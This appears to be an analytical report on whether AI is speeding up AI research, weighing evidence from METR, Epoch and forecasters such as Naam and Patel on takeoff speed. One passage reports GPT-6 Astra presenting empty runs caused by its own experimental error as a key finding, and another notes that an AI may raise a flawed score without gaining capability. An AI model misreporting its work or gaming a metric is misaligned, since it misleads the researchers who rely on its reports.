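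Most of the failures were errors of judgement. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a good example from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities.

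Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, since the models may be meeting the easier requirements. A person still has to find and fix every mistake. But Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

These results are compatible with METR's, because a good research team could work twice as fast with an assistant whose work always needs correcting. Epoch's test is more informative about what comes next, because the speed-up can't grow very far while people have to check everything. Epoch's result also seems to conflict with TasteVal, in which Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, though on ready-made problems with quick scores.

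### A loop five to ten times too weak

The technology writer Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, makes the most developed recent case against an explosion. He expects AI to progress far faster than almost any other technology, but he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself.

Naam draws on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which each point on the capabilities index has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for the loop to be strong enough. The economists' rough estimate was 9 per cent, which would make the loop too weak by a factor of less than two. If it is five to ten times too weak, each point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent. The 16 points gained since February 2025 would then have made research about 27 to 60 per cent more productive, whereas Anthropic's staff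 reported a fourfold gain.

The difference therefore depends largely on how reliable the staff reports are. The 2025 trial is a good reason to discount them heavily, but METR's assessment, published almost six weeks after Naam's essay, is a good reason not to discount them this far. If AI has caused most of a doubling in overall progress, it has probably made research more than 60 per cent more productive, for the reason Linch gives. Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. That no longer looks right for Anthropic, though the range of 1.1 to 2.9 leaves some doubt.

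Others underestimated the change too. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who takes the possibility of a takeoff very seriously, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

Two of his other arguments still hold. Keeping up the pace of progress has taken exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. On this view, a speed-up lasts only while AI's contribution grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, so Anthropic's doubling could fade even if its models keep getting better.

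### Six years of progress in one

The podcaster Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November 2026, he expected it by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months, and that automated research will then fit a huge amount of progress into one year.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* forecasts a year with as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which appeared about six years apart. That would be roughly three times the pace METR estimates for Anthropic today. The speed-ups would grow over a year or more, which is slightly too slow for a hard takeoff.

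Patel cites METR's assessment and OpenAI's figures on internal use of AI. The heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. This shows that OpenAI considers the agents valuable, but it measures research inputs rather than results. Naam, unlike Patel, uses OpenAI's data to argue that the feedback loop from AI to faster AI development is weak, and he sees sharply diminishing returns behind such impressive figures.

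Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by late 2026 they were settling some of the most famous problems in mathematics. He expects models to improve similarly at AI research, because it also rewards great persistence and the ability to combine ideas from neighbouring fields.

### Is AI research more like mathematics or more like management?

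Patel quotes an objection from Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics, even as it starts to automate proof. Patel answers that this hardly matters for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, and they care about many conjectures only because the proofs might lead to new theories. AI companies mainly want to know which training method works best, so working through thousands of small conjectures would be worth much more to them than to mathematicians.

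He offers the transformer as an example. Before 2017, many researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, could make training easier to run in parallel and carry information across long texts. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that tried every promising combination of known ideas might have done so. But the right ingredients are easy to pick out in hindsight. An AI in 2015 would have had to choose this combination from thousands of others and find the computing power to test it.

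The biggest weakness in the analogy is that AI research can take far more time and compute to check. A computer can check a finished proof with near certainty and little compute. AI research is checkable too, but the benefits of some methods appear only at large scale, so a single check can take weeks and thousands of chips.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is defining what to measure. An AI trying to improve a flawed score may raise it without becoming more capable, and people then have to do a lot of work to fix the problem. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game, or whether it could work out general relativity using only text written up to 1700.

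These are good tests, and the last two would be very hard to cheat. But predicting text better doesn't guarantee better judgement, and the harder tests are slower to run. GPT-6 Astra's botched experiment is a small example of Wu's point. The model had numbers to work with but did not detect that they measured its own mistake.

Patel has a stronger reply to the objection that AI is still bad at ordinary jobs. He agrees that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can't replace his video editor. But like Davidson, he argues that learning methods carry over to other fields even when particular skills don't. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for writing and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the methods used later helped with much else. An AI that is good only at AI research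 could therefore invent methods that make its successors good at most things.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* disputes this last step, arguing that an AI needs problems to practise on and can get most of them only through slow, expensive contact with the real world. It also points out that Patel himself once wrote of the need for a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

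*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities from broad ones, and allows for two outcomes if AI gets better only at the kinds of optimisation that AI research rewards. Self-improvement could accelerate without much effect on the wider economy, or it could stall if AI is bad at finding some of the necessary improvements to algorithms. AI's success in fields where answers can be checked probably carries over to writing code, running experiments and comparing scores, which make up a large part of AI research. There is much weaker evidence that it carries over to choosing goals and noticing when a measurement is wrong.

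### What to watch

The most useful thing to track would be whether the speed-up keeps growing while compute grows at a constant rate. A company that doubles its chip purchases may progress faster without any help from AI. But if compute and staff grow as before and the pace still goes from 2 to 3 to 5, AI is almost certainly the reason, and a one-off boost can no longer credibly explain it.

This requires better figures than companies now publish. The economists calculate that the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, but a seven-year average doesn't show whether the last year was faster than the first. They ask companies for the current growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the division of research spending between people, data and compute, and the share of technical advances that come from AI. Anthropic's *Measurements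 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates compute. That would partly meet the requests about research spending and AI's share of advances, but not the one about efficiency.

Generation time is the other thing to watch, and Ord suggests companies might have to report it. The pace of progress is the gain per generation divided by the time between generations. If a new generation arrives every six months and adds ten points, the pace would double if each generation added twenty points or if a new one arrived every three months. With generations six months apart, a hard takeoff would include only one or two, so each would have to bring an enormous gain. Release dates are a poor measure of generation time, since a company can release several models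 from one large training run or use a new model internally for months before releasing it.

| | Pace, with compute growth constant | Time between generations |
|---|---|---|
| One-off boost | Rises once, then holds or fades | Shortens once, if at all |
| Steady acceleration | Rises by similar amounts | Shortens slowly |
| Growing speed-ups | Rises by larger and larger amounts | Probably keeps shortening |

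Repeating Epoch's test would help show whether the gains are broad. If scores on well-specified tasks kept accelerating but the models still made the same mistakes of judgement, the acceleration would be real but limited to such tasks.

All of these measurements take time. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and one that long would take up most of a three-month takeoff. Anthropic plans to permanently embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, where they could track such figures as they change.
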